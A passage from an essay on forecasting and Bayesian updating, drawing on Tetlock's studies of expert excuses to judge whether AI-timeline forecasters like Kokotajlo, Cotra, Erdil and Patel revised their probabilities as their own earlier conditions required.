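Some of these defences are good arguments. A war could delay AI without showing that a forecaster had misunderstood the technology. Tetlock (2002), in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, accordingly treats the rationality of the defences as a question to investigate. The bad-luck defence is the weakest, because it offers a true statement as a reason to ignore evidence. In the election example, an event she gave a 20% chance can easily happen, but it still lowers her probability from 70% to 40%.

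The "right mistake" defence is about decisions and has no bearing on what to believe. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock gave the example of an expert who had predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction, and then said it was better to have overestimated them than underestimated them. That may be sensible policy, but it gives the expert no reason to stay as confident in the theory behind the forecast. Tetlock added that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement, whose members help them produce excuses.

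Tetlock's main evidence against the defences is that experts used them selectively. Many asked for credit because their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none said the same of a rival's. He also rescored the forecasts with allowances for near misses, which helped the hedgehogs because they had more misses to excuse. However, only implausibly large allowances closed the gap with the foxes. Allowances for question difficulty helped both groups but did not close the gap.

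The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on other grounds. He argued, among other things, that the book hadn't tested conditional forecasts, which say what will follow if something else happens first. Dan Gardner and Tetlock respond to this argument in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). It is a fair criticism of the book's main results, because someone with a good theory of inflation can predict what printing money will do without being able to predict whether a government will print it. It applies less to the updating studies, because their experts judged each outcome conditional on a theory, and Tetlock's 2002 chapter follows conditional forecasts of real events as they came due.

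### When "right but early" is a fair defence

AI forecasters will have most use for the timing defence, and a small calculation shows when it works. Suppose an expected breakthrough has a 25% chance of happening each year until it happens on an early view, and a 3% chance on a late view. Someone who starts at even odds between the two views should lower the probability of the early view to 44% after one year without the breakthrough, and to 22% after five.

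A forecaster who believes the early view is right to say, after one year without the predicted developments, that her date may just have been too early, and she needn't change her forecast much. But the excuse becomes less plausible each time she uses it. If she moves the date back by a year every year and stays as confident as ever, she is ignoring the evidence from her earlier misses.

The probability of a breakthrough in exactly year six is 5.9% under the early view and 2.6% under the late view. If the breakthrough comes that year, the likelihood ratio is 2.3 in favour of the early view, whose probability rises from 50% to 70% over the whole period. It would have risen to 89% if the breakthrough had come in the first year. An expert who was several years early therefore deserves some credit, though less than one who was on time. By the tenth year, a breakthrough would favour the late view,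 because it was more probable under that view.

The forecaster can't run this calculation if she only gave a single date. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses fuller forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which experts gave the risk of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years. An expert who puts a risk at 10% within five years and 40% within 25 has stated in advance a 30% chance that the event will happen between years 5 and 25.

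Over the longer horizon, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but had no advantage on changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. Some hedgehogs had also told Tetlock that his original questions were too short-term to show the great trends they had identified. He replied that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about any long-term trend. Similarly, forecasters with short AI timelines and those with long ones can't both be right.

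### Misremembered forecasts

Experts also misremembered their own forecasts. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book, that once an event had happened, experts routinely claimed to have thought it more likely than they had said. According to LeCompte, they also remembered their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were, and hedgehogs made both errors more often than foxes.

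A faulty memory can have the same effect as the seven defences without the expert noticing. Suppose the expert in the election example sees the government survive and recalls having given it a 50% chance of losing ground if her theory was right, when she had really said 80%. Using the remembered figure, she lowers her confidence in the theory from 70% to 63% and believes she has followed Bayes' rule, but she has made only a quarter of the change her original figure required.

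This is the easiest failure to prevent, because the forecaster only has to look up what she wrote. She should record her likelihoods as well as her forecast. If she wrote only "70%", she can still misremember how strongly she had expected the signpost, which determines how far she has to move her forecast. She should also ask her rivals to record their likelihoods, so that she doesn't judge their theory by her memory of it.

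### Leaving the multiplication to a machine

By 1968 Edwards estimated that his poker-chip subjects needed between two and five observations to change their opinions as much as one should have, even though they had no theory or reputation to protect. Tetlock's foxes fit this pattern fairly well, making about 60% of the change their own stated likelihoods implied after both success and failure. Hedgehogs made more than that after success and far less after failure, so a general slowness to update can't explain their behaviour. They seem to have been protecting their theories or reputations.

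Edwards's remedy was to let a computer multiply people's likelihood ratios, and he tried this in his experiment on a fictional war. The computer does the updating, the step at which Tetlock's experts fell short, so pride cannot interfere with it.

CIA analysts tried versions of this in the late 1960s and 1970s. Charles Fisk described one trial in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in 1972. After the border clashes of 1969, analysts judged evidence about whether the Soviet Union would attack China, and Fisk compared the Bayesian results with conventional estimates. Nicholas Schweitzer described another trial in 1976, on the chance of war in the Middle East.

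Trials like these can show whether analysts can use the method and whether its figures differ from their usual ones. They are a poor test of which figures are more accurate. The Soviet Union didn't launch a major attack on China, but that one outcome barely favors an analyst who said 5% over one who said 15%. Forecasts of AGI by a particular date have the same limitation.

The scheme also depends on which evidence people enter. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written for CIA analysts, warns that people seldom take the absence of evidence into account. Suppose a week with reports of troop trains is 50% likely if an attack is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. A quiet week then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and five independent quiet weeks should cut the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were. An analyst who enters only the reports that arrive will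 miss this, and the computer will raise the odds with each report. A signpost with a deadline protects against this error because the forecaster has to enter a result on that date, even if nothing has happened.

According to the same chapter, people's impressions often remain after the evidence for them has been totally discredited. A machine has a clear advantage here, since deleting a report from its list removes the report's whole effect.

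### Small and frequent updates

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2020) studied a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics and more than 400,000 forecasts. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the less skilled tended to repeat their first judgement or make occasional large changes. Tetlock's 2015 book *Superforecasting* describes the tournament's best performers. According to Econlib's (2015) summary, the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster was commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which was about three times as strong a predictor as intelligence.

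Forecasters who revised in small steps did better mostly because their initial forecasts were better and needed less correction. Their advantage does not show that making smaller revisions improves a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who starts with a poor forecast needs a large revision, and splitting it into small steps keeps her wrong for longer.

Probability theory limits how much a forecaster should expect to move in total. She can't expect her next change to be up or down on average, so successive changes are uncorrelated and their variances add. If she starts at p and the question eventually resolves as yes or no, the squares of all her changes must add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Starting at 20%, the total is 0.16, which allows about four moves of 20 points or 64 moves of five points by the time the answer is known. A forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2039 swings by 20 points after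 every major model release is almost certainly overreacting, even if each swing seems reasonable at the time.

An update rule fits this picture. Most news deserves a small change because it is only slightly more probable on one view than another, whereas the forecaster chose a signpost because it would tell her a lot. Moving from 20% to 43% on a single day accounts for a third of her expected total movement. A forecaster who moves only three points, because good forecasters make small updates, has misread the research in a way that would suit a hedgehog, who tends to update too little.

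Foxes have their own weakness, which affects anyone who writes rules by imagining scenarios. Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, then asked again with the possibilities divided into detailed branches, such as referendum results and economic downturns. Their probabilities should have totalled 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 for the whole group and 2.09 for the foxes, because every branch seemed plausible once they had pictured it. When the foxes adjusted their figures to total 1, they didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Kokotajlo's six stages form one detailed branch of this kind. A forecaster who answers such a questionnaire should settle her starting probability before reading the scenario, and should also consider futures nobody has described.

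### Tetlock's experts and AI forecasters

Tetlock's 19% is an average for a group of political experts and shouldn't be applied directly to anyone with an AI timeline. He found that how people thought predicted their accuracy better than what they believed. Someone who derives everything from the growth of computing power could be a hedgehog, as could someone who derives everything from the slow spread of past technologies, so neither camp can use the study to show that the other won't update.

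The three forecasters in the 2023 exchange also made a more explicit commitment than Tetlock's experts did. The experts gave likelihoods, and Tetlock calculated the probabilities they implied. Many of the experts probably didn't know that their answers required a fall of thirty points. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil publicly stated the resulting probabilities themselves, so they knew in advance how far they would have to move. That should make it easier to comply. But a public forecaster also has more to lose by admitting an error, and has supporters who can supply excuses.

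Tetlock's experts had clearer questions, though. Gardner and Tetlock want a forecasting question to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. A question about who will win an election passes, but one about whether "many millions of people" use a coworker AI does not. A forecaster who hasn't changed her forecast may therefore sincerely believe that this stage hasn't arrived, and an observer can't calculate a percentage for her as Tetlock did for his experts.

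Tetlock's method would work on better questions. For AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues already have half of the data, the conditional forecasts their participants gave in 2023, many of them about events that could occur by 2030. Researchers could ask the same people for their new probabilities and divide the actual change by the change their earlier forecasts implied, though participants who started near zero will have had little room to move. Tetlock and his coauthors have since proposed a similar approach to disputes in general, in which rival schools agree on reputational bets and keep scorecards of who honours them.

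## Deciding whether stage four had arrived

In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil said that if stage 4 of the scenario arrived, they would put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 90%, 75% and 30% respectively. In early 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that stage 4 had roughly arrived. Nobody in the discussion that followed claimed to hold the probability they had announced, and Erdil said he didn't. Much of the gap between the announced and current forecasts comes from vague wording and the stage arriving late. The rest is impossible to measure because nobody gave a current probability.

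### Revisions by early 2025

All three had reconsidered their forecasts before then, mostly because of evidence that the scenario didn't mention. Around January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a review under Habryka's dialogue and wondered how their views had changed.

Cotra's had changed most. Around the time of the dialogue she had begun funding benchmarks that test AI agents on real tasks, each taking an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to score close to full marks in two to three years, but it now looked like they would take only 1 to 1.5 years. One commenter objected that in Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, models still failed almost every task that had taken people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that an ordinary specialist would need much longer.

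Greenblatt put his timeline at the geometric mean of Cotra's 2023 timeline and Kokotajlo's, and Cotra said hers was now close to his but a little longer. For remote jobs, the geometric mean of Cotra's 13 years and Kokotajlo's 4 is 7.2, so her median had moved from late 2036 to about 2031.

But Cotra had also expected to be using an off-the-shelf assistant by then to book flights, reserve tables and do simple shopping, and no such product worked well enough. She told Kokotajlo that if one had arrived along with the fast benchmark progress, her timeline would have matched his. He replied that the lack of one hardly counted against his forecast. In a 2021 essay he had dated the age of the AI assistant to 2026, and he expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. Because he had published that date beforehand, Cotra didn't have to wonder whether he had chosen it to fit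 the result.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027, though benchmark scores had risen faster than he expected and big new models had come out more slowly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the timing of the scenario he co-wrote with Kokotajlo was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it.

Erdil cut his median timeline for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30, mainly because of revenue, as he explains in *All of Ege Erdil's Comments + Replies*. He had pictured a leading AI company earning perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and that such revenues were tripling annually, which would take OpenAI past $30 billion in 2026. AI had also improved at mathematics faster than Erdil expected. But agency and coherence over long tasks were about where he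 had thought they would be, so he saw no reason to halve his timeline.

That spring Erdil and Barnett, in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, went over the same ground. Erdil trusted revenue more than test scores because it is objective and because few jobs consist of mathematics. Barnett asked whether someone whose timeline only ever gets shorter shouldn't "update all the way" at once. This is van Fraassen's Reflection principle in everyday language, and Erdil answered that he hadn't updated often enough to show a bias. (Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their April 2026 revision a subtitle reminding readers that they had promised to move in both directions.)

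None of this tested the 2023 numbers. Erdil's median moved from about 2063 to 2055, but we can infer little from that about his probability for 2027. Kokotajlo noticed this problem and asked Erdil for his 10th percentile too.

### The exchange of early 2026

Kokotajlo reopened the subject by pasting his scenario into the comments and writing that "we are roughly at stage 4 now", a few months late, except that models still lacked true continual learning. A commenter replied that if this was what people had imagined as stage 4, the three forecasters were supposed to assign 90%, 75% and 30% to AGI within about two and a half years. The commenter thought all three actually gave lower probabilities, but granted that other evidence might have offset some of the update.

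| What stage 4 described | How it looked in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model that keeps learning from its customers' tasks | Missing. Companies updated their models about once a month, and a commenter doubted that customers' tasks contributed much |
| Many millions of people treat it as a coworker | True for programmers, doubtful for others |
| People hand over passwords and let it run errands | A commenter said this didn't describe their own life |
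| It writes a lot of code | Nobody disputed it |
| Researchers at AI companies claim to be about twice as productive | "Basically right", in Kokotajlo's view |
| Rumours say the company won't release the next version | The same |

Erdil then said he had warned in 2023 that it would be tricky to decide whether the stages had happened. He thought he had been right about this, though his predictions about the pace of progress had been consistently too low. He couldn't remember how he had interpreted stage 4 when he gave his 30%, but he supposed he must have had something more impressive in mind, since he didn't now believe there was a 30% chance of "superintelligent AGI" in the next few years. The world also looked to him like the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, but a rise from 6% to 30% would have needed the 90th or higher.

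Kokotajlo conceded that the world was between stages 3 and 4. Someone who thought it was closer to stage 4 suggested interpolating, but nobody did the calculation. The odds below are weighted geometric means of each person's odds at the two stages.

| | Stage 3 | Halfway | Three quarters of the way | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| Cotra | 50% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
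| Erdil | 15% | 22% | 26% | 30% |

Averaging the percentages instead changes these by about two points at most. So interpolation lowers Erdil's figure by only four to eight points. Even someone who insisted on stage 3 would expect him to give 15%, more than double his starting figure.

### How far the wording excuses

The complaint about vagueness is fair because it came before the result. Habryka and Cotra also made it in 2023, so it is not an excuse that Erdil found later. His use of it in 2026 is weaker, because he inferred what stage 4 must have meant to him from the probability he now holds. By that method, no result could ever require him to update, since whenever his probability fell short of the figure he had stated in advance, he would conclude that he had meant a bigger event.

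Erdil wrote down how he interpreted stages 3 and 5 because Cotra asked him about them at the time, but nobody asked him about stage 4. If people argue in 2027 about whether stage 5 has arrived, they can look up his interpretation.

### A stage that came late

The scenario's lateness explains more than anyone in the exchange acknowledged. Erdil suggested multiplying every wait in the scenario by 1.7. He thought stage 2 had arguably happened in the second quarter of 2025 and stage 3 in the fourth, when he first felt comfortable letting AI write code without checking all of it. With that multiplier, stage 4 would "really happen" in the fourth quarter of 2026.

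His two dates fit a constant delay at least as well, because each stage came three calendar quarters late. In 2023 Kokotajlo wanted to allow for unforeseen delay by adding about three years to a timetable, and thought the others wanted to use a multiplier. The table extends both methods, placing each stage in the middle of its quarter.

| Stage | Scenario | Erdil's judgement | Nine months late | Waits multiplied by 1.7 |
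|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | August 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | February 2025 |
| 3 | February 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| 4 | August 2025 | | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| 5 | February 2026 | | November 2026 | September 2027 |
| 6 | August 2026 | | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Two approximate dates aren't enough to choose between the methods, but the choice determines whether the scenario ends before or after the deadline in Kokotajlo's question, "AGI by 2027".

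The 2023 figures also imply a lower chance of AGI by the end of 2027 if stage 4 arrives late. In the scenario, it arrives 28.5 months before that date. Suppose the chance of AGI is the same in every month after stage 4 arrives. This is crude, and probably overstates the chance in the early months. Each person's figure at stage 4 then determines the monthly chance, and a later arrival leaves fewer months.

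| AGI by the end of 2027 if stage 4 arrives in | August 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 79% | 66% |
| Cotra | 75% | 61% | 48% |
| Erdil | 30% | 22% | 16% |

The commenter had avoided the problem by moving the window, so that the old figures applied to the next two and a half years. This assumes that the delay before stage 4 is not evidence about the delay after it. If everything runs 1.7 times slower, 28.5 months cover only about 17 months of the scenario, and the figures become 74%, 56% and 19%. This calculation would have been a better reason for Erdil to be below 30% than his memory.

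The same reasoning almost completely clears Kokotajlo. He told Erdil that the scenario had never been his median, and quoted his own words from 2023 to show he had expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that. He said his actual prediction was the scenario stretched by another one or two years. Stretching it evenly puts stage 4 between April and November 2026, which is about when it seems to have come. An event that arrives when a forecaster expected it shouldn't move his timeline much, so Kokotajlo's probability should be somewhat above his original 50% and well short of 90%. Lifland and colleagues gave 35–65% for AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That may not be Kokotajlo's own figure, but his 2023 answers support a similar number.

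### Erdil's percentile

Erdil's claim about percentiles is a proper argument, and readers can check part of it. His 2023 answers gave stage 4 at most a 20% chance of arriving on schedule, so its arrival would put the world at the 80th percentile or above. A world at the 75th to 80th percentile falls just short of that, so his reason is close to the "close call" in Tetlock's list of defences.

But near misses do matter here. If a quarter of the worlds he imagined were at least as fast as the actual one, and that quarter included every world with AGI by 2027, then the chance of AGI by 2027 within it was 6/25, or 24%. His probability should be well under 24%, because the actual world is at the slow end of that group and the worlds with AGI by 2027 were mostly at the fast end.

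The decision then depends on whether the 75th to 80th percentile is right. His 2023 median world had AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it happened in July 2025, after a third of that time. How surprising this was depends on how uncertain he was. He didn't publish his uncertainty for the Olympiad, but he did for remote jobs, with a median of 40 years and a fifth of the probability beyond 175. If he was equally uncertain about the Olympiad, and the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, gold in July 2025 falls at about the 75th percentile, as he says. If he was half as uncertain, it falls at about the 91st, which would meet his own test for updating. Most people are surer about next year's mathematics results than about the end of remote work, so the 91st percentile deserves at least as much weight as the 75th.

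The 50% chance he gave the compute-based model in 2023 was also a kind of rule for updating his forecast. In 2026 he blamed his low predictions on having hedged against scaling hitting a bottleneck. Three years without a bottleneck should have raised that 50%. If those years were twice as likely with the model right as with it wrong, it should now be 67%, but he hasn't given a current figure.

### Offsetting evidence, or a broken rule

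Nobody named evidence that would cancel the update. The best candidates, the lack of continual learning and the lack of household assistants, don't qualify because both capabilities are part of stage 4. Their absence is a reason to say the stage hasn't fully arrived, so using it again to discount the stage's effect counts it twice. The cancelling evidence would also have to be strong, and evidence that strong is usually easy to name. Bringing Kokotajlo from 90% down to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 6 against AGI by 2027, and bringing Erdil from 30% to 10% takes nearly 4.

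It is harder to show that anyone broke the rule. Tetlock's experts restated their confidence afterwards, so he could calculate what share of the required change they had made. Erdil said only that he was below 30%, so he could be at 25%, having made most of the change, or still at 6%. The commenter who thought all three had fallen short was guessing at their current views.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored ten predictions about the year's AI that she had made in January. She had given five easier tasks an 80% chance of being achieved by December and five harder ones a 20% chance, so she should have expected five successes. By 13 August AI had achieved about four, counting a mathematics paper that it had achieved "in spirit". She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but didn't think she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities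 for the most extreme outcomes.

One of her reasons is that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. That is a sound reason for a likelihood ratio near 1, but she could have given it in January and presumably knew it when she chose the 80% and 20%. She also wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "really could be this year". That sounds as if she has moved a long way from 20% by 2027, but it doesn't give a probability to compare with her 75%.

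### The video game and the ML engineer

The other two conditions from 2023 have had less attention. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if, in 2025, he saw an AI learn an unfamiliar type of video game in about an hour. In spring 2025 he cited Claude's attempt at *Pokémon*, in which the model took about 72 hours to leave an early cave despite having read many walkthroughs. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and the newer Fable model finished *FireRed* in about 50 hours in June.

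This is fast progress on the weakness Erdil cared about, but it isn't the transfer Cotra had described, since the walkthroughs were in the training data. One of her January predictions comes closer, because it requires an AI to match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* without having read any guides to it. In August the best agents she knew of, helped by software written for the game, won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 runs two levels higher. So Erdil doesn't need to update on this condition yet. Its deadline has passed anyway, and neither of them had said how much a demonstration in 2026 or 2027 should count as evidence.

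Kokotajlo expected that AI could replace his machine-learning engineers, and the agreement about whether it could runs until about November 2027. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) supports him, as does Erdil's remark about no longer checking all the code. A dispute could still arise over whether the work is easy to verify, because a philosopher who doesn't write code can see that a program runs but may miss a bug that quietly spoils the result. Even so, the condition looks likely to be met for most of the simple experiments Kokotajlo had in mind, and it would then be the clearest case in which Erdil is committed to changing his forecast. Neither man mentioned it when they argued about stage 4.

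### Redrafting stage 4

Kokotajlo says that he and others have since run the exercise several times. Participants found the discussion less useful than having to write out their own median scenario, so later versions focused mostly on the writing. This prevents one of the confusions of 2026, since nobody will mistake a thought experiment for a prediction. It doesn't improve the wording, though, because that only happens when someone with a different view asks what a sentence means.

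Stage 4 needed splitting into claims that a stranger could judge. The thresholds here are only illustrations.

| Stage 4 said | It could have said |
|---|---|
| The model is continually trained on customers' tasks | A leading company states that a released model learns from use at least weekly |
| Many millions treat it like a coworker | A named survey finds that 10% of workers outside software hand it an hour's work each week |
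| It handles life admin | A reviewer gives it ten children's parties to organise from one instruction each, and eight go to plan |
| Researchers are about twice as productive | An outside evaluator estimates that AI has at least doubled the pace of research |

The party comes from Cotra's January list, which she scored with help from two AI models. One answered that an AI had probably already organised such a party without anyone documenting it, the other disagreed, and she left the item as unclear. "AI can do this" and "someone has shown AI doing this" are different signposts, and the reviewer in the table settles which one is meant.

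Each claim would also have its own likelihood ratio. Erdil's move from 15% to 30% used a combined ratio of 2.4. Suppose he had assigned 1.5 to continual learning, 1.2 to household errands, and 1.35 to the rest. If only the rest had been in place in early 2026, his forecast would have been 19%, minus some amount for the two claims that had failed, and he could have worked this out without remembering what he had pictured.

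Finally, nobody in 2023 set a review date, and the review took place because Kokotajlo happened to return to an old thread. An entry like the sample one for METR's time horizon has a deadline built in. A scenario needs a review date for each stage, when every participant posts a current probability before reading the others', which Cotra did not do in 2023.

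## Other AI forecasters whose conditions were met

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil said in 2023 how far each stage would move their forecasts, but hardly anyone else in the AI timelines debate has done so. Most people only name an event that would change their mind, so readers can later check the direction of the change but not its size. The best cases come from mathematics, because sceptics often chose it as the test and AI then settled several famous problems between May and November 2026.

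### Sceptics waiting for a novel insight

In 2025 a sceptic on the discussion site LessWrong described how the world should look if AGI were coming before 2030. Language models would be better at *Pokémon*, for example, and might have produced a few novel insights. Such insights would do the most to change the sceptic's mind, but METR's time horizons would also count if the trend continued. The sceptic suspected that much recent progress was an illusion created by training on benchmarks, and expected this to show up in METR's measurements before models reached eight-hour tasks.

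The trend held up, and early in 2026, after METR scored Claude Opus 4.6, the sceptic conceded a bet on task lengths to Kokotajlo and wrote that very short timelines were now more likely than not. The sceptic also switched to research that would be useful sooner, which suggests the change of view was sincere. But the change didn't closely follow the announced condition. By the sceptic's own account, the time horizon wasn't the main reason, and a few months earlier the sceptic had still seen no convincing original insight from a language model. The sceptic also hadn't given a probability in 2025, so nobody can tell whether the forecast moved as much as it should have.

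AI models began solving famous problems soon afterwards. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Whether this was a novel insight depends on what the phrase means. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model applied existing mathematical tools to a problem where they hadn't been used before. Several experts added that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had previously seen no new ideas from language models, was more impressed. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes him calling it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself".

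Another sceptic on LessWrong had predicted that language models might become useful for proving or disproving conjectures without ever inventing new mathematical concepts. By that standard, the Erdős result is no reason to change the forecast. The objection is legitimate because the sceptic made it before the result, but it means that two people waiting for "novel insights" were waiting for different events.

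According to METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how far AI had accelerated discovery, by mid-August AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of further results in October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. By then, anyone who had adopted METR's cautious reading in August had reason to reconsider it.

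### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. Yudkowsky says that over the past thirty years, the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He says that until November, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. That doubt is much weaker for a problem people chose beforehand, just as passing one test picked in advance is stronger evidence for a forecaster than a pass that a company selects from ten tests.

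Yudkowsky's warning is still only half of an update rule, because he gave no probability with it. He thinks the methods should generalise to anything that can be definitely tested, and he counts making AI better at making AI as an example. A forecaster who agrees should change their forecast a lot, and much more than one who thinks AI research depends on slow experiments and judgement.

The proof surprised people, but surprise alone doesn't determine the size of an update. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that a dinner companion asked him, the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, since AI had already made partial progress on the problem. Yudkowsky says that a week before the proof, forecasters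 put it at 2035. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median of December 2035 for a related event, with about a quarter of the probability before 2030. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, including Riemann and Navier–Stokes, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.) But that question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided his models, so the 17 forecasters could leave their answers roughly where they were without contradicting themselves.

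Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, commented before and after the proof. On 7 October, Marcus (2026) said in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system behind OpenAI's results could be a legitimate step towards AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so nobody could tell which it was. That is a defensible reason for a likelihood ratio near 1, and the ratio would change if OpenAI disclosed that information.

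Six weeks later, Marcus (2026) called the new result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He denied that AGI had arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed a gifted mathematician to steer it for months. That inference is sound, but a result that falls well short of AGI can still be evidence for a shorter timeline, if it is much more probable when AGI is five years away than when it is fifty. Marcus gave no date or probability in either post, so how much his forecast changed is unknown.

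Marcus's point about guidance gives a testable condition, which is an important proof that no mathematician steered. Litt had already described the Erdős result as autonomous, so AI had arguably met this condition in May on a smaller problem. If Marcus thinks the Erdős problem was too small, he could name one that is large enough.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, and they argue that the AI proofs have none of these qualities. Alpöge's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, so nobody will read it through. Their definition may well capture why mathematicians value proofs. But a sceptic who had said that AI would never prove a major theorem could use this definition as a defence only if they had meant that kind of proof at the time.

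### Dwarkesh Patel's bottlenecks

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel listed two events, with dates, on which he would take an even bet (Patel, 2025). The first was an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, by 2028. The second was an AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human", by 2032. For example, an AI video editor should understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. He thought the lack of such learning was the main reason companies couldn't use language models as employees.

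An *AI 2027* co-author replied that the two of them roughly agreed about the taxes but differed on learning, for which the co-author's median date was the end of 2028. They had therefore found a question on which their predictions differed, but neither said how much the answer would change their other forecasts.

By December 2025, AI had passed several tests that Patel would once have thought sufficient for AGI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, which it could not. He concluded that his earlier idea of AGI had been too narrow, and headed the passage "Goal post shifting is justified". He expects that by 2030 AI will have made great progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will be shifting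 the goal posts again, saying that "we also need X, Y, and Z".

His forecast hardly moved in those six months. He now expected companies to release an early version of continual learning in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach human level. That puts human level at roughly 2031 to 2036, which includes his June date of 2032. He said beforehand that an early version wouldn't count, so when one appears, nobody can accuse him of making up that excuse afterward.

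Patel's account of 2020 comes from memory, and Tetlock's experts misremembered their old forecasts in their own favour. Patel, however, is reporting his own mistake, so his memory deserves more trust than theirs.

### Short-timeline predictions that came due

Forecasters with short timelines also set conditions, and some of those have failed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The deadline hasn't passed, and under Redwood Research's test the prediction would count as clearly false only from July 2027.

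In a nearer-term prediction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post in late 2025, judged that AI hadn't reached 90% on time, though he called the situation complicated. He also reports that in September 2025, as the 90% prediction was expiring, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company still held something like its original forecast for powerful AI.

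That response may be reasonable, because Greenblatt thinks the share of code AI writes is a poor measure. Anthropic's staff said that AI made them only 20–40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they committed. But sceptics could have made the same argument if AI had written 90% of the code on schedule.

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, and took Anthropic to mean about 50%. If it arrives by then, a reader who had trusted the two equally should raise the odds on Anthropic's view to 0.50/0.06, a probability of 89%. If it doesn't, the odds should fall to 0.50/0.94, a probability of 35%. Anthropic should therefore lose some credibility if its forecast fails, but not most of it. Greenblatt agrees, and adds that the company's supporters should then admit the failure and update.

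Since a single missed prediction is weak evidence, he asked for earlier signposts. Anthropic had published none for 2026, so he worked out a schedule for it, mainly by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*.

| Date | What Greenblatt thought Anthropic's forecast implied |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | About 5 times |
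| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |

The September figure is hard to check because staff estimates of their own speed-up still range from about 1.3 times at OpenAI to 12 times at Anthropic.

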